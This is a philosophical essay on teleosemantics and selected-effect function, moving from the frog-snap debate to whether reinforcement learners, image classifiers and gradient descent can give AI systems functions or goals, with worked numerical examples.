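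On this view, a frog that swallows a pellet has made no mistake in seeing, although it has gained no food. Frogs can still make such mistakes, as when those with damage to the thalamus, a part of the brain, try to catch an experimenter's hand or even their own legs. Neander's theory leaves open how any creature comes to represent what it cannot directly detect. Millikan asks how a tortoise could think that there is food ahead, since nobody can see that a thing is nutritious.

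The two theories disagree more sharply about the kimu, creatures invented by Paul Pietroski, than about the frog. The kimu are colour-blind until a mutation makes some of them respond to red. These kimu enjoy seeing red, so every morning they climb the nearest hill to look at the sunrise or at red flowers. This keeps them away from the snorf, predators that hunt in the valley at dawn, and the mutation spreads for that reason alone. On Millikan's theory, the kimu's signal means that there are fewer snorf this way, even if no living kimu has ever seen one, while on Neander's it means red. If there were a red flag among the snorf, the kimu would eagerly walk towards it.

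Pietroski takes this to show that the kimu are seeking red, and their behaviour supports him. But Millikan and Neander can agree on everything that happened to the kimu's ancestors, including that red set off the signal and that the absence of snorf made responding to it beneficial. They disagree about which of these facts determines what the signal means. The answer depends on which theory one chooses, but neither theory lets an observer choose the answer for a particular animal.

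### What keeps the properties together

Martínez argues that fitness alone could never favour one description over another. Suppose that of every 100 small dark moving things a frog sees, 90 are flies, each worth 1 unit of fitness, and 10 are drifting seeds, each of which wastes effort worth 0.1 units. A frog that snaps at all of them gains 90 − 1 = 89 units. If its detector is for flies, it has 90 successes worth 1 unit each and 10 false alarms. If its detector is for small dark moving things, it has 100 successes worth 0.89 units on average. The total is 89 either way, because both descriptions cover the same snaps.

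Martínez therefore suggests asking what kept the properties together instead of trying to choose among them. Small size, dark colour and nourishment kept occurring together in the frog's habitat because flies breed more flies. Some philosophers think that many natural kinds are clusters of properties that tend to occur together because of an underlying mechanism. Martínez holds that a simple signal represents the cluster that made its selection possible, so the frog's signal represents "fly". If several mechanisms keep the properties together, he chooses the one that brings in the fewest other properties, so that the signal does not represent the earth's whole ecosystem.

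Artiga finds two faults in this. Patterns of light on the retina also occurred regularly along with flies, so they might be included in the cluster. And some things that animals represent, such as the colour red, may not be clusters at all. He therefore starts with Millikan's consumer, which rules out the retinal patterns, and lists the properties that explain the consumer's past success. The signal represents whichever of these properties best explains why the others occur together. Being a fly explains why something is small, winged and nutritious, but being nutritious does not explain why it has wings.

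On both proposals, the pellet and the scrap of meat are mistakes. The result is more complicated for animals with a varied diet. Artiga's main example is the dragonfly, which eats mosquitoes, aphids, leafhoppers and many other insects. One meal was small and nutritious because it was a mosquito, and another because it was an aphid, so no single kind of insect explains both. He accepts that the dragonfly's signal then means "mosquito or aphid or leafhopper", and so on, and that "bug" is only approximately right. A real frog's signal would presumably also mean a list of insects. If so, a frog that caught a nourishing insect new to its habitat would be making a mistake, which is hard to believe.

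Artiga holds that one property explains another whether or not anybody notices, so his theory needs no observer. But he judges an explanation partly by how many properties on a list it covers, and it is not always clear which properties belong on the list. He says that being a bug explains less than being a mosquito because many bugs have no wings. If wings do nothing for the animal that eats the mosquito, they arguably should not be on the list, and being a bug might then explain as much as being a mosquito.

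Neither proposal leaves the mechanism with only one function. Martínez says it has indefinitely many detection functions, and he derives a single meaning from all of them. He doubts that any theory of function could give a detector just one function while still giving the right results for hearts, beaks and wings. David Papineau goes further and accepts that the signal's meaning is also indeterminate in animals without distinct beliefs and desires. That may be tolerable for frogs, but it would be much harder to accept for a person who wants a drink of water.

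### Searle's and Dennett's denials

Participants in the frog debate assume that history gives the snap at least one function. John Searle denies this. In *The Construction of Social Reality*, he argues that nature contains only causes. The heart causes blood to circulate whatever we think, but when we call this its function, we judge the heart by something we value, such as survival. If we valued thumping noises above everything else, we would say that the heart's function was to thump.

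Searle poses a dilemma for historical theories of function. If they define function entirely by past causes, they only describe more causes and leave out the idea that hearts are supposed to do something. If they include that idea, they rely on our values. He also offers the common cold as a counterexample. Colds spread germs, and there would be no colds if they did not, so a historical theory seems to imply that a cold's function is to spread germs.

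Selected-effect theorists can accept the first half of the dilemma, because the norm they mean is descriptive. A child can be below the normal height for her age without anyone thinking that she ought to be taller. The cold is also a weak counterexample. If selection among viruses favoured those that make people sneeze, because sneezing spreads them, then causing sneezes is a function of something in the virus. The patient gains nothing from it, just as a tapeworm's host gains nothing from the hooks that grip its gut.

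Searle can still say that this is not what people ordinarily mean by "function", and he may be right. He is also right that no causal fact forces us to care about selected effects, but caring about a fact does not create it. A geologist may care about a rock's age only because she is looking for oil, but her reason for caring does not change how old the rock is.

Daniel Dennett's denial is harder to answer because he takes selection seriously. In "Evolution, Error, and Intentionality" (1987), he describes a vending machine built to accept American quarters. Someone moves it to Panama, where a local coin of the same size also sets it off. At first the machine makes a mistake whenever it accepts the local coin. Once its new owners adopt it for that purpose, it works correctly, although nothing inside it has changed. Dennett then imagines frogs in a zoo where keepers throw food pellets past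 them. Eventually some frogs have never seen a fly. He sees no exact moment when the frogs' signal stops being about flies and starts being about pellets, and no deeper fact about function in the frog than in the machine.

The zoo frogs show that functions can change gradually, as a theory based on recent selection already implies. The first generation snaps because snapping caught flies for its ancestors. After enough generations in which snapping persisted only because it caught pellets, the explanation is pellets instead. There may be no answer for the generations in between, but the answers for the earliest and latest generations are still not a matter of interpretation.

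Dennett has a better point about the time before the move. No wild frog had ever met a food pellet, so nothing the frogs' ancestors experienced would have distinguished "fly" from "fly or food pellet". The causal test is only a partial reply, because it can show that nourishment mattered but not that the history also settles whether pellets should count.

Philippe Huneman uses the term "weak realism" for a position between these extremes. Roughly, selection constrains which functions we can correctly attribute but does not always leave exactly one. The frog example fits this position well. Nobody could correctly say that the snap is for cooling the tongue, however useful it might be to say so, but several of the remaining descriptions pass every test.

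### The choices that remain

To state a trait's function, an analyst still has to say which population she means. On Sober's account, a trait competes with whatever alternatives the population contains. There can be selection for pumping blood if some animals have hearts and others have none. If every heart pumps and some pump better, there is selection for pumping better. The analyst decides only which population to ask about. It is a causal fact which alternatives existed there and what gave one an advantage over another. If she wants to explain why today's frogs snap, she has to look at the population they came from.

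Causal facts narrow down the period less precisely. Griffiths's proposal ties it to how long a useless trait would take to degenerate, which depends on facts such as mutation rates and how much keeping the trait reduces fitness. These facts don't depend on anyone's choice, but they give only a rough length of time. Two biologists could therefore reasonably disagree about the zoo frogs in the middle generations, though not about the first or the thousandth.

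The level of selection raises fewer difficulties than it seems to, because whether selection acted on a trait at the level of genes, individuals or groups is a causal question. If selection favoured the trait for one effect at one level and a different effect at another, the trait has both functions. Likewise, catching, feeding and surviving are all functions of the frog's trait. A description that mentions only one of them is incomplete, but the trait's functions don't depend on which one is mentioned.

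Most of the remaining choice is in how to describe the effect. Causal facts settle what triggered the snap, what made it beneficial, and why those properties occurred together in the frog's habitat, but not which of these a statement of the function should include. When the frog swallows the lead pellet, its eye has responded to the kind of thing it was selected for responding to, but its tongue has brought in something no frog was ever selected for eating. Both statements are true, so "the snap worked" or "the snap failed" is incomplete until we know which result the speaker means.

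## What a goal requires beyond a function

A frog's snap and a frog's heart both have functions, but the heart has no goal. It can pump well or badly, and if a clot blocks a vessel, it does not look for another way to move the blood. Butlin treats having a function and having a goal as two different ways of being subject to a standard. A glacier has neither, because nothing it does to a valley counts as a mistake. If a history can give something goals, it must either differ in kind from the heart's history or have produced a different kind of part.

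Some philosophers distinguish goals from functions by looking for an internal state that represents an outcome and has the function of bringing it about. Others look at how the system learned to behave as it does.

### Desires as states with functions

Suppose a woman wants chocolate. Her desire sends her to the shop, and as a result she wears down her shoes, spends money and eats chocolate. The desire causes all of these effects, but she wanted only the last. Papineau's chapter *The Teleological Theory of Representation* (1993) identifies the object of a desire as "that effect which it is the desire's biological purpose to produce". By a purpose he means a selected effect. Thirst is a desire for water because earlier thirst led animals to water, and this explains why animals still get thirsty. Papineau also counts effects selected through learning within a lifetime, as when a pigeon learns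 to press a bar to get food.

On this account, the content of beliefs depends on desires. For example, someone who wants food may have a belief that makes him go to the fridge. Going there will satisfy his desire only if there is food in the fridge, so that is the content of his belief.

Natural selection favours whatever leaves more descendants, but evolved desires need not be desires for descendants. Papineau says evolution could have produced creatures whose only aim was to leave descendants, and who worked out each time what would best spread their genes. This was presumably too hard for our ancestors, who instead evolved desires for nearer things, such as warmth and sex, which usually led to descendants. Papineau contrasts us with the imaginary creatures, since people go on eating chocolate when they know it does nothing for their reproductive success. He also contrasts us with insects,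 whose fixed routines hardly respond to new information, whereas people can work out that a new shop round the corner will sell chocolate.

In *Teleosemantics*, Papineau (2016) gives another reason to say that thirst is for water and not for survival. He borrows Neander's idea that each part of an organism has a specific function, which is the most immediate effect it is supposed to have when we divide the organism into parts at that level. If a man drinks and his diseased stomach cannot absorb the water, his thirst has still performed its specific function. If a couple use contraception, their desire for sex has not malfunctioned, and it is not really a desire for children.

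"Most immediate" needs some care, because thirst first makes someone move. But the movement depends on what the person believes. One thirsty person turns on a tap and another walks to a stream. Thirst contributes to getting water in both cases, which seems a good reason to treat getting water as its most immediate effect.

Papineau's 1993 chapter describes how evolution might work against a desire without changing what the desire is for. In its example, Cuthbert Coward wants above all to avoid injury, but if he ran from battle he would lose spoils that would help him reproduce. Natural selection might therefore have made people like him inclined to believe, falsely, that they will not be hurt. If Cuthbert fights and is wounded, the belief has served a biological purpose, but he hasn't got what he wanted.

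The desires in these cases usually helped people reproduce, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises harder cases. Natural selection presumably never favoured a desire to smoke for making people smoke, or a desire to kill one's children for making people kill them. The first time anyone wants to dance round a magnolia tree wearing carrots for horns, that desire has no history. And a desire for rain tomorrow cannot bring about rain.

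Learning might explain the desire to smoke, since smoking can reinforce it. For the other cases, according to the encyclopedia, Papineau could say that people build new desires out of concepts that got their meaning from older beliefs and desires. He would then have to explain why some desires get their content from their parts and others directly from selection.

Millikan's theory deals with new and harmful desires more easily. In *Pushmi-Pullyu Representations* (1995), Millikan says that the systems that form and use desires have two jobs. They are supposed to produce desires whose fulfilment would benefit the person, and to act on those desires so that they are fulfilled. Suppose a man wants to become a celibate monk, and this does him no good in biological terms. The system that formed his desire has failed at its first job, but the desire still has the function of getting him into a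 monastery, because the same system is supposed to act on whatever desires it forms. A desire that nobody has had before, such as to climb Everest backward, gets a function in the same way that a chameleon's new colour pattern does. Millikan adds that a desire, such as the desire to square the circle, may have a function it will probably never perform.

### States that both describe and direct

Millikan uses an example from Elizabeth Anscombe to explain what kind of state a desire is. A list of groceries can be a shopping list or an inventory. If a shopping list does not match what is in the bag, the contents are wrong, but if an inventory does not match, the list is wrong. Millikan calls representations like the shopping list directive and those like the inventory descriptive. Desires are directive and beliefs are descriptive.

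Millikan thinks that simpler creatures use representations that describe and direct at once. When a hen finds food, she makes a call that brings her chicks. The call directs them to come and eat, since that effect explains why hens make it. It also describes the place as having food, since coming is useful only if there is food there. The chicks presumably respond to the call directly, without inferring what to do from a belief about food and a desire to eat. According to Millikan, only an animal that can combine facts with aims has any use for a state that purely describes or purely directs. She suspects that human intentions also do both, because a person who intends to leave at noon steers herself towards leaving and plans the rest of her day around it.

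This view may make directive states too common. In *Teleosemantics and Pushmi-Pullyu Representations*, Artiga argues that Millikan's theory implies that every representation both describes and directs. On Millikan's theory, a representation always has a consumer, a system that uses it and has the function of producing some effect. If a representation directs whatever effect its consumer is supposed to produce in response, every representation directs something. A belief that there is an umbrella in the cupboard would be a kind of instruction, and the difference between beliefs and desires would disappear.

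Papineau's remark that beliefs have no results of their own suggests what a goal requires beyond a function. A belief about an umbrella might help someone stay dry, lend the umbrella to a friend or throw it away, depending on what she wants. None of these is the effect the belief is supposed to have. A desire to stay dry, however, has the same object whether it leads her to the cupboard or to a taxi. So it matters that a creature can combine the same desire with different beliefs.

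Papineau denies that frogs have desires, even though a frog's snapping at flies has a function. His reason is that frogs apparently have no central system in which different pieces of information serve a common aim. One channel of visual information guides a frog's snapping, another guides it around obstacles, and a third makes it jump away from looming threats. Damage to the visual system can remove one of these abilities and leave the others intact.

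On this approach, a system has a goal if it contains a state whose function is to bring about some outcome, and it can use the information it has to bring about that outcome in different ways. A heart has no such state. Someone would have to look inside an unfamiliar system to find out whether it has one.

### Dretske's conditions and an image classifier

Fred Dretske offered conditions for action that require less inner machinery. As Butlin presents them, a piece of behaviour B is an action if:

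1. the system has internal states of a type R that correlate with some feature E of its surroundings,
2. the system learns to do B when it is in such a state, and
3. it learns this partly because the states correlate with E.

A bird that pecks at various things may find that red pellets taste good. Some state of its visual system occurs when red pellets are in view, and because of this correlation, reward leads the state to cause pecking. Dretske says that the state now represents red pellets and that the bird's "thought" that one is there governs its pecking.

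Dretske requires learning partly to exclude things like thermostats. A thermostat has a state that correlates with low temperature and turns on the heating. Dretske also discusses the scarlet gilia, a plant whose flowers change colour at the height of summer, so something in it must correlate with the season. Neither the thermostat nor the plant seems to be acting on a thought.

Daniel Dennett objected in 1991 that it is unclear why learning must establish these connections, when evolution or design could establish the same ones. Butlin calls the appeal to plants and thermostats "simple but unsatisfying". It shows that action requires more than a state that correlates with something and causes a response, but not that the missing requirement is learning. A spider builds its first web without practice, yet it is at least as tempting to say that the spider is trying to build something as that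 a bird is trying to eat a pellet. Butlin suggests that agents should have some independence from what their designers knew, or more generally from the information that went into their original form. He admits that a full defence would need more than this, and accepts the learning requirement in order to discuss a different problem.

The problem is that Dretske's conditions admit AlexNet, the image classifier. After some training, a certain pattern of activity in AlexNet correlates with pictures of pandas. AlexNet learns to give "panda" a high probability when that pattern occurs, and it learns this because the pattern correlates with pandas. All three conditions therefore hold. But AlexNet does not seem to be trying to do anything. Butlin says that it performs the function of classifying images, just as the heart performs the function of pumping. (Dretske himself wrote in 1993 that genuine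 artificial intelligence was impossible, because nothing could be both artificial and a product of learning. Butlin finds this surprising, since Dretske had already discussed networks that learn.)

### The instrumental view

Butlin thinks AlexNet lacks goals because its outputs never help it do anything later. Its answer to one picture does not affect which picture comes next, and its training compares each answer only with the correct label for that picture. A system that learns by reinforcement is in a different position, since what it does now affects the situations it will face and the rewards it can get there. His "instrumental view" says that an entity is an agent if and only if:

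1. it responds selectively to some of its inputs, as a result of a process that includes learning, and
2. this process is sensitive to instrumental value.

Being sensitive to instrumental value means that information about which inputs follow from which outputs influences the process, and that the process has the function of promoting a specific kind of feedback over whole episodes of interaction with the environment. Butlin intends agents and systems with goals to be the same things.

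Butlin requires that a system learn to do things because they lead to later success. Having learned something and also behaving in ways that lead to later success is not enough. If an engineer programmed a robot with the quickest route through a particular maze, each turn would help the robot reach the exit, but the robot would have learned nothing.

His main example is DQN, the system that learned to play Atari games from the pixels on the screen and the score. DQN estimates a quantity Q(s, a), which is the total reward it can expect if it takes action a in state s and then continues to play. Nobody tells it the true value. It sees only how the score changes and what appears on the screen next, so it has to improve each estimate by using its other estimates. The rule is

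Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α × [R + γ × Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

R is the immediate reward, s′ is the next state, and a′ is the action with the highest estimated value there. The discount factor γ makes later rewards count for less. The quantity in brackets is the temporal-difference error, the gap between the old estimate and a better-informed one. The learning rate α determines how much of that gap the system closes at each step.

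Suppose a game starts in a room with two doors. Taking the right door earns 1 point and ends the game. Taking the left door earns nothing but leads to a second room, where pressing a button gives 10 points and ends the game. Let α be 0.5 and γ be 0.9, and let the estimates start at zero.

On its first run, the system happens to go left and press the button. Going left earns nothing and leads to a room whose button still has an estimated value of 0, so the estimate for going left stays at 0. Pressing the button earns 10, so the error is 10 and the estimate for the button rises to 5.

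On another run, the system tries the right-hand door. The error is 1, so the estimate rises to 0.5. Going right now looks better than going left, and a system that always chose the action with the highest estimate would keep going right even if going left were better. Such learners therefore sometimes try other actions.

The next time the system goes left, it arrives in a room where the best action has an estimated value of 5. The error is 0 + 0.9 × 5 − 0 = 4.5, so the estimate for going left rises to 2.25, already more than the 0.5 for going right, which gives its reward immediately. With more runs, the estimates approach 10 for the button, 9 for going left and 1 for going right.

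Going left never earned a point by itself. The system learns to go left because of where that leads, which is what Butlin means by learning to do something for its instrumental value. AlexNet's training has no such step, because credit for labelling one picture correctly never passes back to its answer for an earlier picture.

### Habits and plans

The same calculation shows how weak this notion of a goal is. Suppose the system presses the button for the second time, which raises the button's estimate to 7.5, and the button then stops giving a reward. On the next run, the system goes left, and the estimate for going left rises from 2.25 to 4.5 because the button's estimate has not yet fallen. If the system keeps going left, it takes seven unrewarded runs for the estimate for going left to fall below 0.5. A person who learned that the button no longer worked would stop going to the room, and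 an animal that kept going would seem to be acting out of habit.

Papineau's 1993 chapter makes a related point against a proposal he associates with Dretske, that a desire is satisfied by whatever result reinforces the behaviour it prompted. Papineau regards reinforcement as a primitive way of getting things done, because it gives an animal a new desire for the means instead of the knowledge that the means works. He has often satisfied a desire for chocolate by going to the corner shop, but has not come to want to visit the shop for its own sake. If a desire can be satisfied without reinforcing anything, satisfaction cannot consist in reinforcement.

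Butlin's account is meant to separate the standards that apply to agents from those that apply to hearts and classifiers. He says it is not meant to describe a person with a goal in mind, or an animal whose behaviour is goal-directed rather than habitual.

Some reinforcement learners do plan. Butlin describes R-Max, which learns one table of what each action leads to and another of how much reward to expect in each state. It chooses by calculating the results of every sequence of actions over a fixed number of steps. Once its tables showed that the button no longer gave reward, R-Max would immediately go right. Its two tables also look a little like separate beliefs and desires. An estimate in DQN is more like the hen's call, since it both predicts reward and makes the system act.

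Monte Carlo control is simpler than either. It plays many complete games, records the total reward that followed each action in each state, and averages those totals. In the game with two doors, it would record 10 after going left and pressing the button, and 1 after going right. It never represents which room a door leads to. Butlin still counts it as sufficient for agency, because the states an action leads to affect the totals, and the totals change what the system does.

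### What the view excludes

A multi-armed bandit problem is like a row of slot machines that pay out at different rates. A system has to learn which machine pays best, but pulling an arm never changes the situation it faces next. Butlin therefore says that systems built for such problems are not generally agents, because although they learn from rewards, they have nothing to learn about how one choice affects the options that follow.

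This seems too strict if we compare a bandit learner with Papineau's pigeon. If each press of the bar brings food and leaves the pigeon facing the same bar, its task is hardly different from playing a slot machine, yet it seems natural to say that the pigeon presses the bar to get food. Butlin could answer that the pigeon can also learn longer sequences, so the process behind its pressing is sensitive to instrumental value even though this task doesn't require that. The pigeon and the bandit learner would then differ in how they can learn rather than in what they did here.

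Pure planners fail for the opposite reason. A programmer gives a planner a complete model of its environment, and the planner calculates the best policy from it. Its choices depend on their later consequences as much as any agent's do, but it has learned nothing. Butlin says that planners "have little autonomy".

Dennett's objection is strongest here. Suppose R-Max has explored the two rooms and filled in its tables correctly, and a programmer types the same entries into a planner. Both systems look ahead, find that going left leads to 10 points, and go left. On the instrumental view, only R-Max has a goal. Its independence from the programmer matters if we want to know whom to credit for the choice, but it is less clear why that independence should affect whether the system is trying to reach the button.

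Butlin counts a system as an agent even if its policy is fixed after training. Butlin prefers to define agency in terms of actions. An output is an action if the right sort of learning explains why the system produces it, and this remains true after the learning has finished. If agency instead required the ability to learn in the right way, the system would stop being an agent when training ended, even though it would perform just as well. Butlin's account also means that a new system that begins by choosing at random becomes an agent gradually, as learning comes to explain more of what it does.

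DQN and AlexNet differ in why each came to respond as it does. Defining an action as an output that comes from reasoning at the time would avoid this appeal to history, but Butlin replies that it would not separate the two systems, since neither does much reasoning before it responds.

### A copy that behaves the same

The hardest case for the instrumental view is a system that learned by supervised training to do exactly what a reinforcement learner does. If we know which action a trained reinforcement learner takes in each state, we can train a second network using those actions as the correct answers. For the game with two doors, the second network needs only two examples, one for going left in the first room and one for pressing the button in the second. The two systems then play identically, but on Butlin's account only the reinforcement learner has a goal.

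Butlin admits that, in a sense, the copy goes left because of the 10 points. The original learned to go left because that led to the points, and the copy's training data came from the original. But the copy's own learning was not sensitive to whether going left led to points. The original would eventually have changed its behaviour if the button had stopped giving points while it was still learning, whereas the copy, learning from the same two examples, would still have learned to go left. Butlin concludes that talk of instrumental value in the copy's case is "merely an interpretative gloss" on the function it learned to compute.

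The two histories do differ in this way, but it is less obvious that this difference should determine whether a system has a goal. Suppose the engineers made the copy because the original scored well. The copy's disposition to go left then exists because it reproduces a disposition that led to the 10 points, so leading to those points could be its proper function on Millikan's definition. Butlin can accept this, since he thinks a thing can have functions without goals, but he then has to explain why a copy can inherit a function from the original but not a goal.

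Butlin would presumably answer that goals require the system's own learning to have tracked what its actions led to. This is consistent, but it fits poorly with what he says about systems that no longer learn. Once the original's policy is fixed, it too will keep pressing a dead button forever. Neither system can now respond to a change in the rewards for its actions. Nobody watching them play could tell them apart, and knowing which one had a goal in his sense would not help anyone predict what they would do next.

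Butlin suggests testing his view on biological cases, but leaves this to others. It would count in the view's favour if most animals turned out to be agents while most plants, populations and parts of organisms did not.

### Having a goal and having a particular goal

On the instrumental view, the learning process must have the function of promoting some kind of feedback. In DQN, that function came from the engineers who designed the learning algorithm, so whether a system has goals depends partly on other people's purposes. But like the sheepdog's disposition to circle, it does not depend on what anyone says about the system afterwards.

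The view is much less helpful for determining which goal a system has. Butlin explains the actions of reinforcement learners by their contribution to greater reward. Taken literally, this means that every reinforcement learner has the same goal, whether it plays Atari or finds its way through a maze. We could describe the goal more specifically by saying what the reward was for, but in the game with two doors there are several candidates, because every run that earned the 10 points also included reaching the second room, pressing the button and receiving the number that the algorithm used to update its estimates. On Papineau's account, we would look for a desire and ask which effect it has the function of producing, but a system like DQN may have no separate desire to examine, only estimates of how much each action is worth. If someone moved the 10 points to another button after training,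 the system would go on pressing the old one, and we couldn't tell from the instrumental view alone whether it was achieving its goal or missing it.

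## Whether gradient descent is a kind of selection

Whether pressing the old button still counts as success might depend on what training selected the pressing for, but only if training is a kind of selection. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023), which asks how a language model's words could be about anything, accepts that these models go through something like learning but finds it less clear that they go through the relevant kind of selection.

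Butlin thinks the resemblance is close enough for training to create functions. He describes a pattern with five elements that natural selection and learning share:

1. an entity with features that may persist or change,
2. an environment,
3. inputs from the environment to the entity,
4. outputs that depend on the entity's features and affect the environment, and
5. feedback from the environment, which determines which features persist.

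In natural selection, the entity is a population and the features are its members' traits. The input is the conditions a new generation faces, the outputs are what the animals do, and the feedback is how many offspring they leave. In training, the entity is a network and the features are its weights, or the dispositions the weights produce. Butlin says that training preserves combinations of weights that have the right effects and modifies those that have the wrong ones. The features that persist then have functions, as selected traits do.

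In *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection*, Arthur (2026) admits that the analogy between gradient descent and natural selection is imperfect. He starts from the three conditions for natural selection that the biologist Richard Lewontin gave in 1970: variation within a population, differences in fitness that result from it, and the inheritance of those differences. An ordinary training run has only one network, whose weights vary over time, so rival versions never exist side by side. The network does not reproduce, because the computer overwrites the old weights with new ones. A typical step also changes most of the weights a little, rather than keeping some and discarding others.

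Gradient descent and selection are most alike in their feedback. But even there, Butlin's fourth element hardly applies to AlexNet, because AlexNet's answers don't affect its surroundings.

### A change that nobody tried

Suppose a network has a single weight, w = 0.5, and multiplies its input by that weight. The input is 1 and the correct output is also 1, so the actual output of 0.5 is too low by 0.5. If the loss is half the squared error, it is 0.125, and its gradient is (0.5 − 1) × 1 = −0.5. With a learning rate of 0.1, the new weight is

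0.5 − 0.1 × (−0.5) = 0.55

The new weight of 0.55 lowers the loss to about 0.101. The computer found it by running the network at 0.5 and using calculus to work out how the loss would change if the weight were slightly different. The network had never produced an output with a weight of 0.55 before the computer made the change. So the effects of an earlier weight of 0.55 can't explain why the network has this weight, in the way that earlier stripes deterring flies explains why zebras have stripes.

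Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, consider a related objection. They say the crucial difference between training and natural selection is that mutations are random, whereas training adjusts weights to reduce loss. They doubt that this matters to teleosemantics, because both processes optimise something and so create "a clear sense of a goal". They are right that randomness is not essential, since none of the main definitions requires it. Hearts could still have spread because they pumped blood even if useful mutations had been more common than harmful ones.

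But this reply doesn't address the larger difficulty. A selected-effect explanation needs earlier instances that had the effect, and a gradient step doesn't. With a learning rate of 1 instead of 0.1, the weight would go straight from 0.5 to 1. The network would then be disposed to give exactly the right answer, although it had never given that answer before. If training stopped there, nothing that a weight of 1 had done would explain why the weight was 1.

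If training continues, the claim becomes partly true. On the next example the error is zero, so the gradient is zero and the computer leaves the weight alone, whereas it would have changed a weight that gave a wrong answer. What the weight has done now explains why it is still there, though not how it got there. Similarly, in biology, selection explains why a mutation spreads or persists, but not why it occurred. Since mutations don't occur because of what they will do, selection has to explain why organs suit their uses. But in gradient descent, the direction of each step explains most of why weights suit theirs, and retention explains only why a good weight stays unchanged.

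Training usually takes many small steps, so it combines calculation with trial. The computer runs the new weight of 0.55 on the next example and uses the remaining error to calculate the next step. The calculation can be wrong about a large change. A learning rate of 3 would move the weight past 1 to 2, and the loss would rise to 0.5. Wang (2026), in *Training, learning and inference*, reports that in small language models, predictions from local slopes often failed to match the effect of a complete update. The paper is a single-author preprint and needs independent checks, but it gives a reason to treat each step as a guess that is tested the next time the network runs.

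### An action that earned a reward

Policy-gradient methods, a common kind of reinforcement learning, raise the probability of actions that led to reward. Suppose a system can go left or right and stores a preference for each, h(left) and h(right). It turns these into probabilities by the rule

P(left) = e^h(left) / (e^h(left) + e^h(right))

Both preferences start at 0, so each action has a probability of 0.50. The system happens to go left and receives a reward of 1. The learning algorithm adds to each preference the product of the learning rate, the reward, and the rate at which the logarithm of P(left) rises with that preference. The last factor is 0.5 for the left preference and −0.5 for the right. With a learning rate of 0.1, the preferences become 0.05 and −0.05, and P(left) rises to 1/(1 + e^−0.1), or about 0.525.

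Nobody told the system that left was the correct answer. If it had gone right and received the same reward, the probability of going right would have risen to 0.525. If going left had earned nothing, neither probability would have changed. The system is now more likely to go left because it went left and this brought a reward. In a very similar way, an infant becomes more likely to give a piercing cry because that cry brought its father.

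The computer still uses calculus to work out which changes to the preferences would make going left more likely, rather than trying out alternative changes. But it makes going left more likely because of what happened when the system actually went left. In supervised learning, the label provides the direction of change even if no output has ever been right. Policy-gradient learning is therefore closer to selection than supervised learning is.

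A single rewarded action is more like one successful birth than the spread of a trait. Even if going right would have earned 2, the system's first move would still have made going left more likely. Going right would tend to overtake going left only over many runs, because each attempt at going right would produce a larger change. This system is also a bandit learner, since its choice does not affect what it faces next. It has no goal on Butlin's instrumental view, so a process can closely resemble selection without giving a system goals in his sense.

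### One equation for selection and learning

Mathematicians and biologists have found a closer connection than these toy cases suggest. Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, starts from an equation that describes how the average value of a trait changes in a population:

change in average θ = Cov(w, θ) + E(w Δθ)

Here θ is the trait's value and w is relative fitness. The covariance, Cov(w, θ), is positive if individuals with more of the trait leave more offspring. The other term is the average change in the trait from parent to offspring, weighted by the parent's relative fitness.

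Frank rearranges this into a general rule for a change in parameters:

Δθ = Mf + b + ξ

The force f is the slope of performance with respect to the parameters, and the metric M rescales the steps. The bias b includes momentum carried over from earlier steps, and ξ is random noise. Frank shows that natural selection, gradient descent and many other learning methods fit this form.

The heart variant that spread from 50% to 52.4% of a population in one generation illustrates the rule. If the variant has a value of 1 and the ordinary heart a value of 0, f is the difference in their relative fitness, 0.10/1.05, or about 0.095. M is the variance, which is 0.25 in a population split evenly between them. Multiplying f by M gives about 0.024, the observed increase of 2.4 percentage points. In the one-weight network, f is 0.5 and M is the learning rate, 0.1, so the change is 0.05.

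*Direct From Darwin* (2026) makes a similar connection using Lande's equation, a standard description of how selection changes average traits. The paper calls the equation "literally gradient ascent" and attributes the habit of contrasting evolution with gradient methods to one tradition in computing. This correction is useful because a population does tend to move up the slope of average fitness, although nothing in nature calculates the slope.

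But two processes can share an equation and still differ in whether they need variation among existing individuals. For the hearts, M is the variance among living animals. If every animal had the same heart, M would be zero and there would be nothing to select. For the network, M is a number that an engineer chose, and the weight changes even though there are no other networks to select among. If we apply the original equation literally to one network, the covariance is zero, because a population of one has no variation. The whole update then falls under the remaining term, which in biology covers changes such as mutation.

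Frank moves the gradient into the force term by letting the population's spread shrink until only one set of parameters is left, and replacing the variance with another way of scaling the step. This is legitimate mathematics, but it removes the comparison between actual variants that a selected-effect explanation relies on. Frank also stresses that the Price equation is descriptive and holds whatever causes the change, so we cannot use it to determine whether the cause was selection.

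He places learning methods on a spectrum from those that use one set of parameters to those that use a whole population. Stochastic gradient descent, which averages the gradients from a batch of examples, and Adam, a popular method that uses the history of earlier steps, both fall somewhere between. But these methods sample examples or earlier steps, not competing networks. A batch of 32 examples tests the same weights 32 times, and the earlier weights in Adam's history are more like ancestors of the current weights than competitors.

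### Training with a population

Some training methods do compare variants. CMA-ES, which Frank describes, draws many sets of parameters at random from around a current best guess and measures how well each performs. It then moves the guess towards the better performers, giving the best ones the most weight, and adjusts how widely it searches in each direction. Engineers use methods like this when they cannot calculate a gradient.

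A simpler version would test the one-weight network at 0.45, 0.50 and 0.55. The losses are about 0.151, 0.125 and 0.101, so the method keeps 0.55. The gradient step also led to 0.55, but here the weight has that value because it gave a better output than the other two. CMA-ES is a less clear case because it averages the best candidates, so its new guess may be a combination it has never tested. But sexual reproduction also produces untested combinations, and biologists do not conclude from this that the parents' traits were not selected.

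*Direct From Darwin* cites a 2021 result that random mutation of a network's weights approximates gradient descent with added noise. Two training runs could therefore follow nearly the same path, although only the one using mutation compared rival sets of weights. This difference matters for selected-effect theory because the theory is supposed to explain why a feature is present, and the two runs call for different explanations.

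### Verdicts under different definitions

Ordinary gradient descent is not natural selection in Lewontin's sense, because it has no population of reproducing individuals. A network's weights also cannot have functions under Neander's definition for physiology, which is written in terms of organisms, genotypes and inclusive fitness. An evolutionary training method that copies successful candidates with small changes can meet Lewontin's conditions, but it would still not fit Neander's definition.

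Arthur's definition is far more permissive. He says a system undergoes cumulative selection if its features vary randomly, some of its states persist longer than others, and each state persists about as well as the ones just before it. The definition doesn't require a population. For example, someone who spins all 23 letter wheels of a lock at random once a second would need about 10²⁵ years to spell a particular phrase. If each wheel stays in place once it shows the right letter, the phrase appears in about ten minutes, even though there is only one lock and nothing is copied.

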